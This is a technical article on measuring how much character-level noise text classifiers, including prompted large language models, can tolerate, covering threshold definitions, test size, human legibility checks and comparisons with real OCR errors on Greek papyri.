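| Four document types | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
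| Sixteen subtypes | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Dating | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Average noise tolerance differs almost sevenfold between the easiest and hardest tasks. Tolerance also varies between models on the same task. For document type, c90 ranges from 5% for a byte-level model to 12.5% for the n-gram model, so a model's own threshold is a better guide than the average.

These figures come from a mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions, but they are a fair guide to pure substitution. Repushko and Chepel repeated the test with substitutions alone for two models on each of the three classification tasks. c90 stayed the same in five of the six cases and fell from 5% to 3% in the sixth.

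The 90% rule is easier to pass when the chance baseline is high. In separating documents from literature, the n-gram model has a clean macro-F1 of 0.898 and the baseline is 0.491. The model can fall to 0.808 and still pass, even though it has lost 22% of its advantage over the baseline. In sorting documents by type, where the baseline is 0.121, it fails before losing 12% of that advantage. The model is still more robust on the first task when scores are measured above chance. At 20% CER, it kept 89% of its above-chance score when separating documents from literature and 71% when sorting by type.

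The limit for dating shows why the definition should fit the decision. The best dating model is wrong by 55 years on average on clean text, so the 90% rule allows an average error of 61 years. At 20% CER the error is 97 years, far more than the rule allows. Yet Repushko and Chepel say that for a first rough sorting it is usually enough to place a papyrus in the Ptolemaic, Roman or Byzantine period, which requires a precision of about 150 years. By that fixed standard, text with far more than 3% errors might do. But for a papyrologist who needs the right century, even perfect text is not enough, because the model gets the century wrong for about a third of the papyri.

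### Text length and test size

Text length can change a threshold as much as the task does. When the n-gram model sorts documents by type, c90 is 3% for papyri of fewer than 100 letters and 15% for longer ones. When it separates documents from literature, c90 is 10% for the short papyri and 25% for the longer ones.

Part of the gap for document type probably comes from group size. With only 128 short texts, the interval is wide. The score for these texts at 10% CER was 89% of their clean score, so at 5% it was probably above 90%, and they failed there only because the lower end of the interval was too low. The longer papyri show the same effect. Together they have a c90 of 15%, but when Repushko and Chepel divided them into five length groups, four of the groups had a c90 of only 10% or 12.5%.

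The invented classifier makes the effect of test size easy to calculate. On 1,000 messages, its retention at p = 5%, R, is 95.8% (910 right answers against 950). If k answers are right both times, l are lost to the noise and g are gained, the standard error of retention is approximately

SE = √[ k(1 − R)² + lR² + g ] / (k + l).

With k = 900, l = 50 and g = 10, the standard error is 0.80 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, at 94.2%, so the classifier fails the 95% rule at p = 5%. At p = 2%, its retention is 98.9%. If noise at that level makes 15 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct, the lower end is about 98%, which passes, so c95 is 2%.

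Now suppose the tester has 10,000 messages and the same proportions of answers change.

| Messages | Retention at p = 5% | Lower end of interval | c95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 94.2% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.3% | 5% |

The classifier and the noise are identical, but the threshold has more than doubled. It would take about 3,900 messages for the lower end to reach 95%. (The formula is a normal approximation for paired results. It treats the ratio of the two scores as a straight line near its estimated value and leaves out the variation between noise seeds.)

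Two thresholds are therefore comparable only if their test sets are of similar size, and failing the rule doesn't prove that a classifier can't tolerate the noise. With 1,000 messages, the interval at p = 5% runs from 94.2% to 97.4%, so the result is undecided. It helps to report an undecided result separately from a clear failure, where the whole interval lies below the limit.

### What a threshold doesn't mean

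A threshold depends on more than the model. The papyrus study's n-gram method has a c90 of 20%, 12.5% or 10% depending on which of the three classification tasks it performs, and text length and test size also change these figures. A statement such as "this model tolerates 10% noise" is incomplete without the task, the texts and the kind of noise.

The noise threshold isn't a safe operating limit either. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean text makes 10 errors per 1,000 documents. With noise, it can make 109 and still keep 90% of its clean accuracy. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error, which a threshold based only on clean accuracy doesn't reflect.

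Real input also varies in quality, while the test applies the same corruption rate to every document. Suppose half of the customer messages are clean and half have 10% of their letters replaced. The average corruption rate is 5%, which is the threshold found with 10,000 messages, but the invented classifier's accuracy is 89.5%, compared with 91% when every message is corrupted at 5%. An accuracy of 89.5% is only 94.2% of its clean score, below the 95% target.

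The classifier's accuracy need not drop abruptly at the threshold. The dating models lose about a tenth of their accuracy by 5% CER and a fifth by 10%, with no sudden drop near their c90 of 3%. When the n-gram model sorts documents by type, its accuracy collapses between 20% and 30% CER, well above its c90 of 12.5%.

Finally, a high threshold can go with poor accuracy on clean text. In the papyrus study, the control trained only on line lengths has a c90 of at least 50%, the highest level tested, but a macro-F1 of only 0.567. The n-gram model shows a similar pattern on very short texts when separating documents from literature:

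| Letters in the text | Macro-F1 on clean text | c90 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 0.596 | 20% |
| 20 to 49 | 0.846 | 1% |
| 50 to 99 | 0.855 | 12.5% |

The model looks far more tolerant of noise on texts of under 20 letters than on slightly longer ones, but only because it has so little accuracy to lose on them. Repushko and Chepel put the 20% figure for these short texts in brackets and say it carries no information. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every input, and Nguyen and Chen (2023) describe such a model in *FiRo* as extremely robust but of little use. A threshold should therefore always appear next to the clean score and the chance baseline.

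### When people can't read the text

When noise is so heavy that people can't recover the label, a wrong answer is no longer clearly a fault in the classifier. The customer's message still goes to the wrong department, but a better classifier may not be able to prevent that. The company may do better to improve the input or ask the customer to write again.

One solution is to base the threshold on human performance. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this for image recognition in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. With about 2,000 participants, they measured how much frost, blur and other changes people could tolerate in photographs before their performance dropped. They then required a vision system to be at least as accurate within that range as on the original photographs. The equivalent for text is the highest corruption rate at which people still choose the right label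 about as often as on clean text. If the classifier loses accuracy below that rate, we can reasonably attribute the loss to the classifier.

No published noise threshold would suit every test. Nguyen and Chen point out that experts disagree about how much noise readers can tolerate. Some studies found that scrambling the inner letters of words or mixing upper and lower case had no effect on readers, while others found that mixed case and swapped letters sometimes stopped people from understanding the text. Nguyen and Chen argue that testing at one noise level is inadequate because people might fail at that level too. Testing at several levels shows whether the classifier's accuracy starts to fall while the text is still easy to read.

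Changing a character can change the correct label even when the text stays readable. One of Nguyen and Chen's examples, from a task of detecting contradictions, pairs "Tom testified against John" with "Tom refused to turn on his friend". The second sentence contradicts the first, but changing the second "Tom" to "Tim" removes the contradiction, so a classifier that then changes its answer is probably right. Random substitution will seldom produce such a neat change, but when labels depend on names or numbers, it is worth checking by hand some of the answers newly marked wrong.

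Studies of reading can disagree partly because they measure different things. *Reading without spaces* summarises a 2006 experiment in which people read sentences with swapped letters fairly fluently, but looked at the words for longer and went back more often. Hahn and Bisk (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, gave 16 people newspaper articles in which 10% or 50% of the words contained swapped letters or real misspellings. The errors slowed the readers down, and when half of the words had errors, even the correct words took longer to read. Yet the readers answered 72% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70% in an earlier experiment with error-free versions of the same articles. People need to understand a text to label it, so these results suggest that they could still classify text with many such errors.

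Words with randomly substituted letters are probably harder to read than words with swapped letters. Swapping two letters keeps all the letters of a word, and a real misspelling usually keeps most of them. In *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, 40 people circled the words they couldn't understand. Most circled no words with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two, but they circled nine out of ten random letter strings, such as "eoynam". In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) compared swaps and substitutions directly, using road signs in a driving simulation. People found it harder to reject "Hihgway" as a non-word than "Hifpway", which has the same two letters replaced with others. The task was to spot non-words, not to work out their meaning, but the result suggests that a word with substituted letters looks less like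 the original than one with swapped letters does.

The number of changed letters doesn't reliably show whether people can still read a text. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of words with some letters replaced by lookalike characters. A simple statistical model based on the number of replaced letters and the distance from the original word agreed with the researchers' own judgements of legibility only 56.7% of the time. Random letters may affect legibility differently from lookalikes, and whole documents provide context that single words don't. The most reliable way to find the legibility limit for a particular test is to ask a few people to read the texts.

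### A small human check

Fifteen readers are enough for a rough answer. For the customer messages, the check could work like this:

1. Draw 100 messages from the test set, with equal numbers from each class, and take the versions at p = 0, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% from the files that the classifier received.
2. Divide the readers into five groups of three. Every reader sees each message once, with 20 messages at each noise level, and the levels rotate between groups so that three people read every version.
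3. Ask for a label from the classifier's own list, even if the reader has to guess, and add a box to tick if the message is unreadable.
4. Calculate the readers' accuracy at each level and compare it with the classifier's accuracy on the same 100 messages.

Hahn and Bisk used a similar rotation with four versions of each article. The rotation keeps readers from seeing a clean message first and then recognising its damaged version. Requiring readers to guess when unsure makes their scores comparable with those of the classifier, which also assigns a label every time. At ten seconds per message, each reader needs about 17 minutes.

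The readers should know the subject well enough to label clean messages correctly. Seth and colleagues recruited people online, excluded 686 after a first quality check, and noted that many of the attempts were spam. They removed anyone who scored below 70% on examples the researchers had labelled. A tester who screens readers this way should use separate practice messages, because selecting readers by their answers to the clean messages in the test would inflate the human score on clean text.

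Disagreement between readers is also useful, because if they agree on the label of a clean message but not on its damaged version, the damage has probably removed the evidence for that label. When Seth and colleagues collected data for their test set, three annotators each chose one of four answers for every pair of damaged words. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, and two of the three agreed on another 43.6%.

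The invented classifier is 58% accurate at p = 30%. If human readers score 90% at that level, most of the classifier's loss is avoidable, but if they score 60%, the text may contain little more information that the classifier could use. With 100 messages per level, the margin of error is roughly 6 to 10 points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart but too large to locate the human limit exactly. The messages that readers label correctly and the classifier gets wrong are the best place to look for faults in the classifier. If the classifier clearly beats the readers, it may be using a shortcut such as message length.

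### Reporting the threshold

A reader needs the conditions of the test to make sense of a threshold. For the invented classifier, a complete statement would be:

> The classifier scored 95% on clean text and had a c95 of 2% on 1,000 customer messages, which had a median length of 40 letters and were split equally between two classes (chance baseline 50%). The c95 is the highest tested corruption rate at which the lower end of the 95% interval for retention is at least 0.95, provided this also holds at every lower tested rate. We trained the classifier on clean text and used it without spelling correction. We tested corruption rates of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30% with one noise seed, replacing each corrupted letter with a different letter chosen uniformly at random from a–z. We calculated the intervals with a paired normal approximation.

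## Testing a large language model used as a classifier

A large language model can classify text without any training for the task. The user writes a prompt that lists the labels, adds the document and asks for one label in reply. The test works as before, but it needs a few extra rules, because a prompted model replies in free text, may answer the same question differently each time and may write out its reasoning first:

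1. Put the document in a slot in a fixed prompt, and corrupt only the text in the slot.
2. Fix the answer format, and write the program that reads the replies before running any noisy text.
3. Count right labels, wrong labels, refusals and unreadable replies separately at every noise level.
4. If the model samples its answers, collect more than one per document.
5. Record the model version, the limit on reply length and whether the model reasons before answering.

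### What to corrupt

For the invented customer messages, the prompt might look like this:

```
Choose the label that fits the customer message.
Labels: complaint, other
Reply with the label only.

Message: {text}
Label:
```

The noise belongs only in the message. If it also turned "complaint" into "comqlaint" in the list of labels, the model might copy the damaged label, and the scoring program would mark a correct choice as wrong. Adding noise to the instructions would test something that never happens in use, since the company writes the prompt itself.

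Published tests differ in which parts of the prompt they corrupt. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, put typing errors into Japanese multiple-choice questions but left the answer options intact. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 models and also kept the instructions clean, but allowed typos in both the questions and the answer options. Answer options correspond to label names, so the Japanese design, which leaves them intact, is closer to classification.

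Many prompts also include a few solved examples. Mibayashi and Ohshima used five clean ones, while Zhao and colleagues normally used three that were as noisy as the test items. Clean examples are more realistic for a company that writes its prompt once. Adding examples is unlikely to make a model more robust. When Zhao and colleagues varied the number from none to five, scores rose for two of the three model families, but the loss from typos stayed almost the same.

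A prompt can also warn the model about errors, but the effect is hard to predict. Zhuo and colleagues put invisible characters into mathematics problems, and telling Qwen3-30B to remove them raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. When Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that accounted for noise on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on text with typos fell in all four conditions. A test should therefore include a warning only if the prompt in daily use will contain it, and the warning should then appear at every noise level, including zero.

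Counting the characters that actually changed is still worthwhile. Ganesh and colleagues found that converting requests to lower case changed accuracy by 0.0 points in all 28 models they compared. The most likely explanation is that the requests were already in lower case.

### Turning replies into labels

Noise can change the form of a reply as well as the choice of label. A model that normally answers "complaint" may respond to a garbled message by asking what the customer meant. Suppose a prompted model classifies the 1,000 customer messages like this:

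| Reply | Clean text | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 930 | 760 |
| Wrong label | 65 | 140 |
| Refusal or question | 0 | 30 |
| Unreadable | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy falls from 93% to 76% overall, but only from 93.5% to 84.4% among replies that contain a valid label. The main score should cover all 1,000 messages, because leaving out invalid replies would reward a model for answering only the easy ones. The breakdown still helps identify what to fix. Of the 170 extra failures, 65 are unreadable replies, which a better prompt or a more flexible parser might fix. Another 30 are refusals, which the company may welcome if it can pass those messages to a person.

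A strict reading program makes such failures visible. Ganesh and colleagues removed articles and punctuation, ignored capitalization, and then accepted only exact label names. Mibayashi and Ohshima used a looser program. It looked for an option letter after a Japanese word for "answer", then for a letter at the end of the reply, and finally took the first separate A, B, C or D anywhere in the text. The final rule can assign an answer to a model that was still discussing option A when it reached its length limit. A tester who uses such rules should log how often each one applies. If the final rule applies more often as noise increases, the accuracy curve partly measures the reading program.

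The limit on reply length can lower measured accuracy even more. Ganesh and colleagues allowed 20 tokens, which is enough for a label but not for reasoning followed by a label. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 0% on the voice-assistant requests because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens before it reached an answer.

A length limit that cuts off only some replies is harder to spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related reasoning model, had the largest loss from typos in that study, 25.9 points. If typos made its reasoning longer, some of that loss may have come from the limit. Counting the replies that reach the limit at each noise level would show whether this happened.

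Mibayashi and Ohshima limited replies to 1,024 tokens for reasoning models and 64 for the others. Even with the higher limit, one reasoning model scored 70.3% on clean questions and 74.0% when the only change was replacing digits and Latin letters with wider versions. Chance or unfinished replies could explain the difference of 14 questions out of 384, so the wider characters probably didn't help.

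### Repeated answers and reasoning

Language models usually sample each token at random according to its probability. Several of these studies set the temperature to zero, so that the model always outputs the most probable token. Even then, the labels from a model accessed over the internet may vary slightly between runs, so it helps to run the clean test set twice. If 3% of the labels differ between the two clean runs, and 4% change at p = 1%, the character substitutions have had very little effect.

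When the model samples its answers, the tester can either ask again about the same corrupted text or corrupt the document afresh. With m noise seeds and k answers per corrupted text, the variance of a document's average score is

V = σₛ²/m + σₐ²/(mk),

where σₛ² is the variance between seeds and σₐ² is the variance between answers to the same text. For a fixed total of mk answers, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when k = 1. New seeds are therefore a better use of the budget than repeated answers. A small sample with several answers per text is enough to estimate σₐ².

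Letting the model reason before it answers can change both its clean score and its apparent robustness. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 school mathematics problems. When it had to answer directly, it solved 42 of the clean problems and 40 after letters were swapped in 10% of the words. When it worked step by step, it solved 90 and 70. Direct answering lost only two points because its clean accuracy was already low.

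Studies disagree on whether built-in reasoning helps a model handle typos. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on four tasks, with 100 questions each. Clean accuracy averaged about 91% with reasoning on or off, but neighbouring-key errors in 10% of the words lowered it by 14.7 points with reasoning and 9.3 without. Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B did better with reasoning, solving 68% of mathematics problems at their lightest level of typos, compared with 50% without it. Part of the GPT-5.4 gap could be chance because the samples are small, and the two studies used different noise. A tester should run the model in the mode its users will choose, or in both.

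### Why a mathematics test can't replace a classification test

Many studies of noisy prompts use mathematics problems because the answers are easy to check. Zhao and colleagues included both mathematics and a form of classification. Their program imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard and never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words. They measure the typo rate per word, so 10% is roughly p = 2% for five-letter words.

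The classification task was language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The Qwen models' average score hardly changed at 10% noise. On grade-school mathematics problems, their score fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at 70% noise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are more fragile.

Comparing the two tasks at the same noise levels gives a less simple picture. These are the scores of one model, Gemma 3 4B, averaged over four languages:

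| Typos per 100 words | Language inference | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| 40 | 49.3% | 42.7% |
| 70 | 43.2% | 38.8% |

Inference was more fragile than mathematics when measured by how much above-chance accuracy the model kept. Guessing gives 33% accuracy on inference, which has three labels, and almost 0% on mathematics. From the lightest to the heaviest noise, the model kept 44% of its above-chance accuracy on inference and 72% on mathematics, even though its raw accuracy fell less on inference (12.6 points) than on mathematics (15 points).

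Zhu and colleagues' results show the same reversal. The researchers describe yes/no questions about a passage as comparatively robust. With neighbouring-key errors in 30% of the words, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 87.8% to 54.9% on these questions and from 84.5% to 19.1% on mathematics. The drop is half as large on the yes/no questions, but 54.9% is only about five points above the 50% expected from guessing. The model kept 13% of its above-chance accuracy on the yes/no questions and 23% on mathematics.

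A mathematics score therefore can't show how much noise a classifier tolerates, and it can overstate or understate that tolerance. Solving a mathematics problem usually requires every number and several correct steps, while a label may depend on one word or on evidence repeated throughout a document. The replies also differ in length; Zhao and colleagues allowed 200 tokens for a worked solution and five for an inference label.

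Multiple-choice questions are somewhat closer to classification, because the model picks from a fixed list. In the Japanese study, wrong keys lowered average accuracy across 11 models from 60.9% to 54.2%, and swapped keys lowered it to 56.2%. One wrong key can change a whole word, because Japanese typists enter sounds in Latin letters and software converts them to Japanese characters. Multiple-choice questions also test knowledge that a classifier may never need.

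### What the mathematics tests reveal

The mathematics tests are more useful for studying how language models cope with damaged words. Zhuo and colleagues left the instructions unchanged and asked for the answer as a single whole number in a marked box. They made four edits in each chosen word or shuffled all its letters. The table shows accuracy with typos in 30% of the eligible words and with all eligible words shuffled.

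| Model | Clean | 30% typos | 100% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96% | 69% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94% | 75% | 90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 50% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96% | 68% | 58% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 96% | 62% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% | 63% | 36% |

The models perform almost equally well on clean text but very differently on damaged text, and which one does better depends on the type of damage. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B solved twice as many problems as Llama-3.1-70B when the letters within words were shuffled, but fewer when the problems contained typos. The typo results are a better guide to random substitution because typos remove some letters and add others, while shuffling keeps every letter of a word.

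Larger Qwen3 models were more robust in many of Zhuo and colleagues' comparisons, but not in all of them, although the paper calls the pattern consistent. With 30% typos and no reasoning, the 235B model scored 50%, while the 14B model scored 54% and the 32B model scored 62%.

The paper's main text gives Qwen3-30B accuracies of 61.6% with light typos, 81.5% with light shuffling and 57.5% with invisible characters. These come from reasoning mode, and without reasoning the accuracies are 48.2%, 71.6% and 43.4%. The main text also gives 57.5% as the accuracy with three invisible characters per visible one, but in the detailed results that is the accuracy with one, and the accuracy with three is only 2.2%.

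In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant introductions of three lengths before the problems. The clean accuracy reported for the middle length, 0.035, is almost certainly a misprint, since the other two are 0.936 and 0.932. They conclude that introductions don't make shuffling more harmful, which fits the results when up to 70% of the words are shuffled. But when all the words were shuffled, adding an introduction of any length lowered accuracy from 41% to about 1%.

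Tao and colleagues attribute the harm from character noise to token fragmentation, but a changed letter both splits the word and puts a wrong letter into the resulting tokens. Zhuo and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the models clean problems with one character per token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4%, compared with 94.1% normally, and Llama-3.1-70B solved 88.3%, compared with 93.6%. Splitting each word at a random point lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For large models, most of the harm therefore seems to come from wrong letters in the tokens rather than from splitting. Small models depend more on familiar tokens, and Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9% to 24.0% when it read single characters.

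Zhuo and colleagues also checked whether models restore the text before solving the problem. With typos in 30% of the eligible words, Qwen3-30B wrote out a correct version of the text in 67% of its replies and a faulty one in 30%. It solved 70% of the problems it had restored correctly and 4% of those it had restored wrongly. This doesn't prove that restoring the text helps, because lightly damaged problems are easier both to restore and to solve.

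A direct test found that rewriting the text helped little with typos. Accuracy was 48.7% when the prompt required rewriting, 47.6% when it forbade it and 48.2% when it didn't mention it. Rewriting helped more when 30% of the words were shuffled, with accuracy of 76.0% when it was required, 68.8% when it was forbidden and 71.6% when it wasn't mentioned. A classifier that may reply only with a label cannot rewrite the message, but this probably reduces its accuracy only slightly when the errors are typos.

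To support their comparison of typos with filler, Zhu and colleagues also ran a length-matched test, giving Llama-3.1-8B five versions of the same 500 mathematics problems. Fragmentation here means the number of new tokens divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Filler such as "um" | 63 | 1% | 68.6% |
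| Neutral extra words | 62 | 1% | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 62 | 8% | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 8% | 68.2% |

The key comparison is between neutral extra words and neighbouring-key errors, which have the same length but very different fragmentation. Their accuracy differs by two points, or ten problems, which is weak evidence. Swapped letters caused the same fragmentation as neighbouring-key errors but reduced accuracy less than the extra words did. The losses are also much smaller than in the study's main experiment, where the same model at the same nominal rate scored 51.8% with neighbouring-key errors and 42.0% with swaps.

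Zhu and colleagues rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had solved the clean version. A one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after adjusting for the change in length. That makes length an unlikely cause. However, the analysis pooled texts with 5% to 30% of their words damaged. Fragmentation rises with the number of damaged words, so some of its apparent effect may come from the amount of damage.

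They also intervened inside four models, using 100 problems for each. While a model processed damaged text, they replaced its attention pattern, its token embeddings or both with those from the clean text. Clean attention alone reliably lowered accuracy in three models, and clean embeddings alone reliably raised it in only one. Replacing both recovered 45–71% of the lost accuracy in three models. This fits their finding that models use the attention they give to damaged pieces.

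### Accuracy, probabilities or change in output

Label accuracy should be the main metric, because it measures what the user cares about and needs only the model's replies. But it misses any change too small to flip the label.

Label probabilities can show the evidence weakening earlier. If the software reports token probabilities, the tester can multiply them to get P(y), the probability that the model writes label y, and then rescale over the list of labels:

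q(y) = P(y) / Σ P(y′).

Suppose noise lowers q for "complaint" from 0.98 to 0.60. The answer is still right, but slightly more noise could change it. Long labels are at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Ganesh and colleagues analysed confidence only on a dataset whose labels are mostly one or two words long, and they warn that label length affects the result even there. Single-token codes such as A and B avoid the problem, provided the tester also swaps them in case the model is biased towards one letter. If the model reasons first, its label probability depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so one run may overstate its certainty.

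A third option is to measure how much the whole set of label probabilities moves. One simple measure is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ | q(y) on clean text − q(y) on noisy text |,

which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. In the example with two labels, D is 0.38. Like the measure of unchanged answers that Hendrycks and Dietterich define, D needs no correct labels and doesn't show whether the answers are right.

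The model's loss on the input text is a poor substitute for any of these. Loss per token is the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens, so it is lower when the model predicts each next token better. Chan and colleagues measured GPT-2's loss on text with random character substitutions, and how much the text it generated differed from its output on the clean version.

| Characters replaced | Loss per token | Difference in output (0 to 1) |
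|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.10 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 0.93 |

A loss of 7.21 is equivalent to choosing among about 1,360 equally likely tokens, and 6.73 to choosing among about 840. By this measure, GPT-2 seems to perform better at 50% than at 30%, although its output moved even further from the original.

This is probably because noise changes the tokens over which the loss is averaged. Heavily damaged text breaks into very short pieces. There are fewer plausible short pieces to choose from, so each token is easier to predict, but the text contains more tokens. If the 50% version has at least 7.2% more tokens than the 30% version, its total loss is higher. When Chan and colleagues instead replaced whole tokens, keeping the number of tokens fixed, loss per token rose from 8.57 at 30% to 10.24 at 50%.

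Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, since substitution doesn't change the length of a text. The result would still measure how well the model predicts the text, not whether it chooses the right label.

### Only older models have results

Searches of recent research papers found no test of classification under character noise on any model released since July 2026. The recent studies used older models. In July 2026, Ganesh and colleagues published tests of families such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. The newest general-purpose model in Mibayashi and Ohshima's October 2026 study was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The newest models in Zhu and colleagues' study were GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-9B, but neither was tested on a standard classification task such as sorting messages by topic.

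High clean accuracy isn't evidence that newer models handle character errors better, though they may well do so. GPT-5.4 without reasoning had the highest clean average in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, at 90.8%, but lost slightly more to neighbouring-key errors than GPT-4o did. Larger models within a family were more robust only in some cases. With 10% typos, Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

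Anyone choosing a current model will therefore have to run the test, which is fairly cheap when the replies are single labels. Testing 1,000 messages once without noise and with three random seeds at each of four noise levels takes 13,000 requests. At about 100 tokens per request, that is 1.3 million tokens, though a model that reasons before answering could use many times more.

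## Comparing random substitutions with real errors

A random substitution test spreads wrong letters evenly over a text and makes every wrong letter equally likely. Real errors follow patterns caused by keyboards, letter shapes, pronunciation and damaged originals. A classifier can therefore lose more or less accuracy on real input than its curve suggests, even with the same number of errors.

### How real errors differ

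Typists often hit a key next to the right one or press two keys in the wrong order. Scanning errors replace characters with similar-looking ones, as when "rn" becomes "m", which counts as two edits (a substitution and a deletion). Writers who are unsure of a spelling go by sound, which may produce another real word, such as "there" for "their".

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, classified about 40 real German errors by hand. They found that 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. The sample is small, so each share could be off by about 15 points. Still, random substitution never drops a letter and seldom replaces one with a letter that sounds similar.

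Real errors also repeat. Sperduti and Moreo describe a 2007 study by Agarwal and colleagues of call-centre logs, emails and text messages, in which people used the same abbreviations consistently and some repeated the same mistakes. A classifier trained on such text can learn a recurring misspelling as if it were a word. Some odd spellings are deliberate, such as "goooood" in a review, which gives the classifier extra evidence of the sentiment.

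Error rates also vary between documents and may be linked to length or class. Among the papyri that Repushko and Chepel put through a handwriting recogniser, those with many errors tended to be damaged, cursive and short, so the highest error rates tended to occur in texts that already contained little evidence for a classifier.

When errors are more common in one class than another, a test that uses the same substitution rate for every message can hide a serious loss of accuracy in that class. Suppose complaints arrive with 10% of their letters wrong and other messages arrive clean. If a given error rate lowers accuracy equally in both classes, the hypothetical classifier of customer messages recognises 84% of the complaints and 95% of the other messages. A test that applies the average error rate of 5% to every message predicts 91% for both.

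### How common real errors are

The best-documented rates of real errors come from corrected writing. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, collected texts in four languages in which people had marked and corrected the errors. They report the share of tokens (here words and punctuation marks) that needed an edit. The last column below gives the corruption rate that would alter the same share of five-letter words.

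| Writers | Tokens edited | Equivalent p |
|---|---|---|
| English, native students | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Czech, native students | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Russian, learners and heritage speakers | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| English, learners (three collections) | 6.6–11.7% | 1.4–2.5% |
| Czech, web discussions | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| German, learners | 16.8% | 3.6% |
| Czech, young Romani speakers | 20.3% | 4.4% |
| Czech, learners | 22.1% | 4.9% |

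These rates include errors of grammar, punctuation and word choice, so the rate of wrong letters alone is lower. They are also somewhat uncertain. In their experiments, Náplava and colleagues give a different figure for the Czech learners, 27.1%, perhaps because they measured it on another part of the collection.

Figures for uncorrected typing errors are rougher. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* lists typo rates of 1.8% for single sentences from film reviews, 2.9% for full film reviews and 2.8% for Yelp reviews of businesses. If these are shares of words, they correspond to p of about 0.4–0.6%. The paper doesn't explain how it counted typos, and its figure of 10.7% for DBpedia, a collection based on Wikipedia, probably includes many correctly spelled names.

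Recognisers make far more errors. Anagnostes, a system for reading Greek papyri, had an average character error rate of 17.9% on 914 test lines, ranging from 12% on clearly written lines to 26% on lines with gaps. The relevant part of the accuracy curve for ordinary typed text is therefore usually below p = 5%, while error rates for difficult handwriting can fall anywhere on the curve.

### A test on real recogniser output

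The papyrus study offers the most direct comparison of synthetic noise with real errors. Repushko and Chepel first measured how much synthetic noise their classifiers tolerate, then ran the same classifiers, without further training, on text that Anagnostes had transcribed from photographs.

They couldn't simply plot the real results on the synthetic curves, because the papyri with many real errors are also the short and damaged ones. Instead they gave every papyrus its own matched synthetic copies:

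1. Anagnostes read the photographs, with no language model and no correction of its output.
2. A program matched each line it read to the same line in the published edition and counted the edits between them.
3. Another program took the clean text of those lines and added exactly as many scattered errors, using the study's usual mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions. It did this five times with different noise seeds.
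4. Each classifier labelled the clean text, the real output and the five copies.

All versions of a papyrus have the same length, date and type, and the same number of errors, so any consistent difference in score must come from the kind of errors.

Of the 1,009 papyri they tried, 550 had no usable image. Others had too few readable lines or letters, or a CER of 50% or more. That left 373 papyri with 7,584 matched lines. Their median CER was 22.1%, and a quarter had a CER above 31%.

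They could test sorting by document type on 220 papyri. The table gives macro-F1 for four models. fastText is a simple neural classifier that, like the n-gram model, relies on short strings of letters.

| Model | Clean text | Real output | Synthetic copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 0.861 | 0.823 | 0.501 |
| fastText | 0.797 | 0.714 | 0.434 |
| Byte-level model | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.384 |
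| Character network | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.580 |

The n-gram model's score fell by 0.04 on real output and by 0.36 on the copies, although both contained the same number of errors. The 95% interval for the difference between the two noisy scores is 0.25 to 0.39, so chance can't explain it. A program that always guessed the most common type would score 0.144 on these papyri. The n-gram model kept 95% of its margin over that baseline on real output and 50% on the copies.

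The ranking also changed. The four models finished in the same order on real output as on clean text, but on the synthetic copies the character network moved from last to first. Someone who chose a model from the synthetic results would have picked the worst of the four on real output and lost 0.17 of macro-F1. Choosing by retention would have been no better, because the character network also kept the smallest share of its clean score on real output (88%, against 96% for the n-gram model).

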